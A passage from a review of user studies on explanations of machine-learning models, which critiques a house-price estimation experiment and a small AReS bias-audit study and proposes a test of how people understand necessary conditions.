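*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker results. The 236 participants estimated house prices with help from a model. Each saw either no explanation, feature importance scores, a single counterfactual or a counterfactual with ranges. Only those who saw ranges estimated prices significantly more accurately than those who saw no explanation. The three types of explanation did not differ significantly from each other, although the paper describes ranges as superior. Ranges also did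 not make participants significantly better at predicting the model's output, a task closer to the purpose of a global explanation than estimating prices.

Warren and colleagues mention a study relevant to audits of AReS, a method that summarises how different groups could change their outcomes. The study suggested that these summaries can help developers detect bias, but Warren and colleagues question whether its 21 participants were enough to show a reliable effect.

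None of these experiments tested global necessary reasons, and no published user study appears to have done so. In a useful test, researchers would tell participants that admission requires a pass, then ask what happens to an applicant without a pass and to an applicant with one. The correct answers are "rejected" and "can't tell". The second question would show whether participants wrongly assume that a pass guarantees admission.
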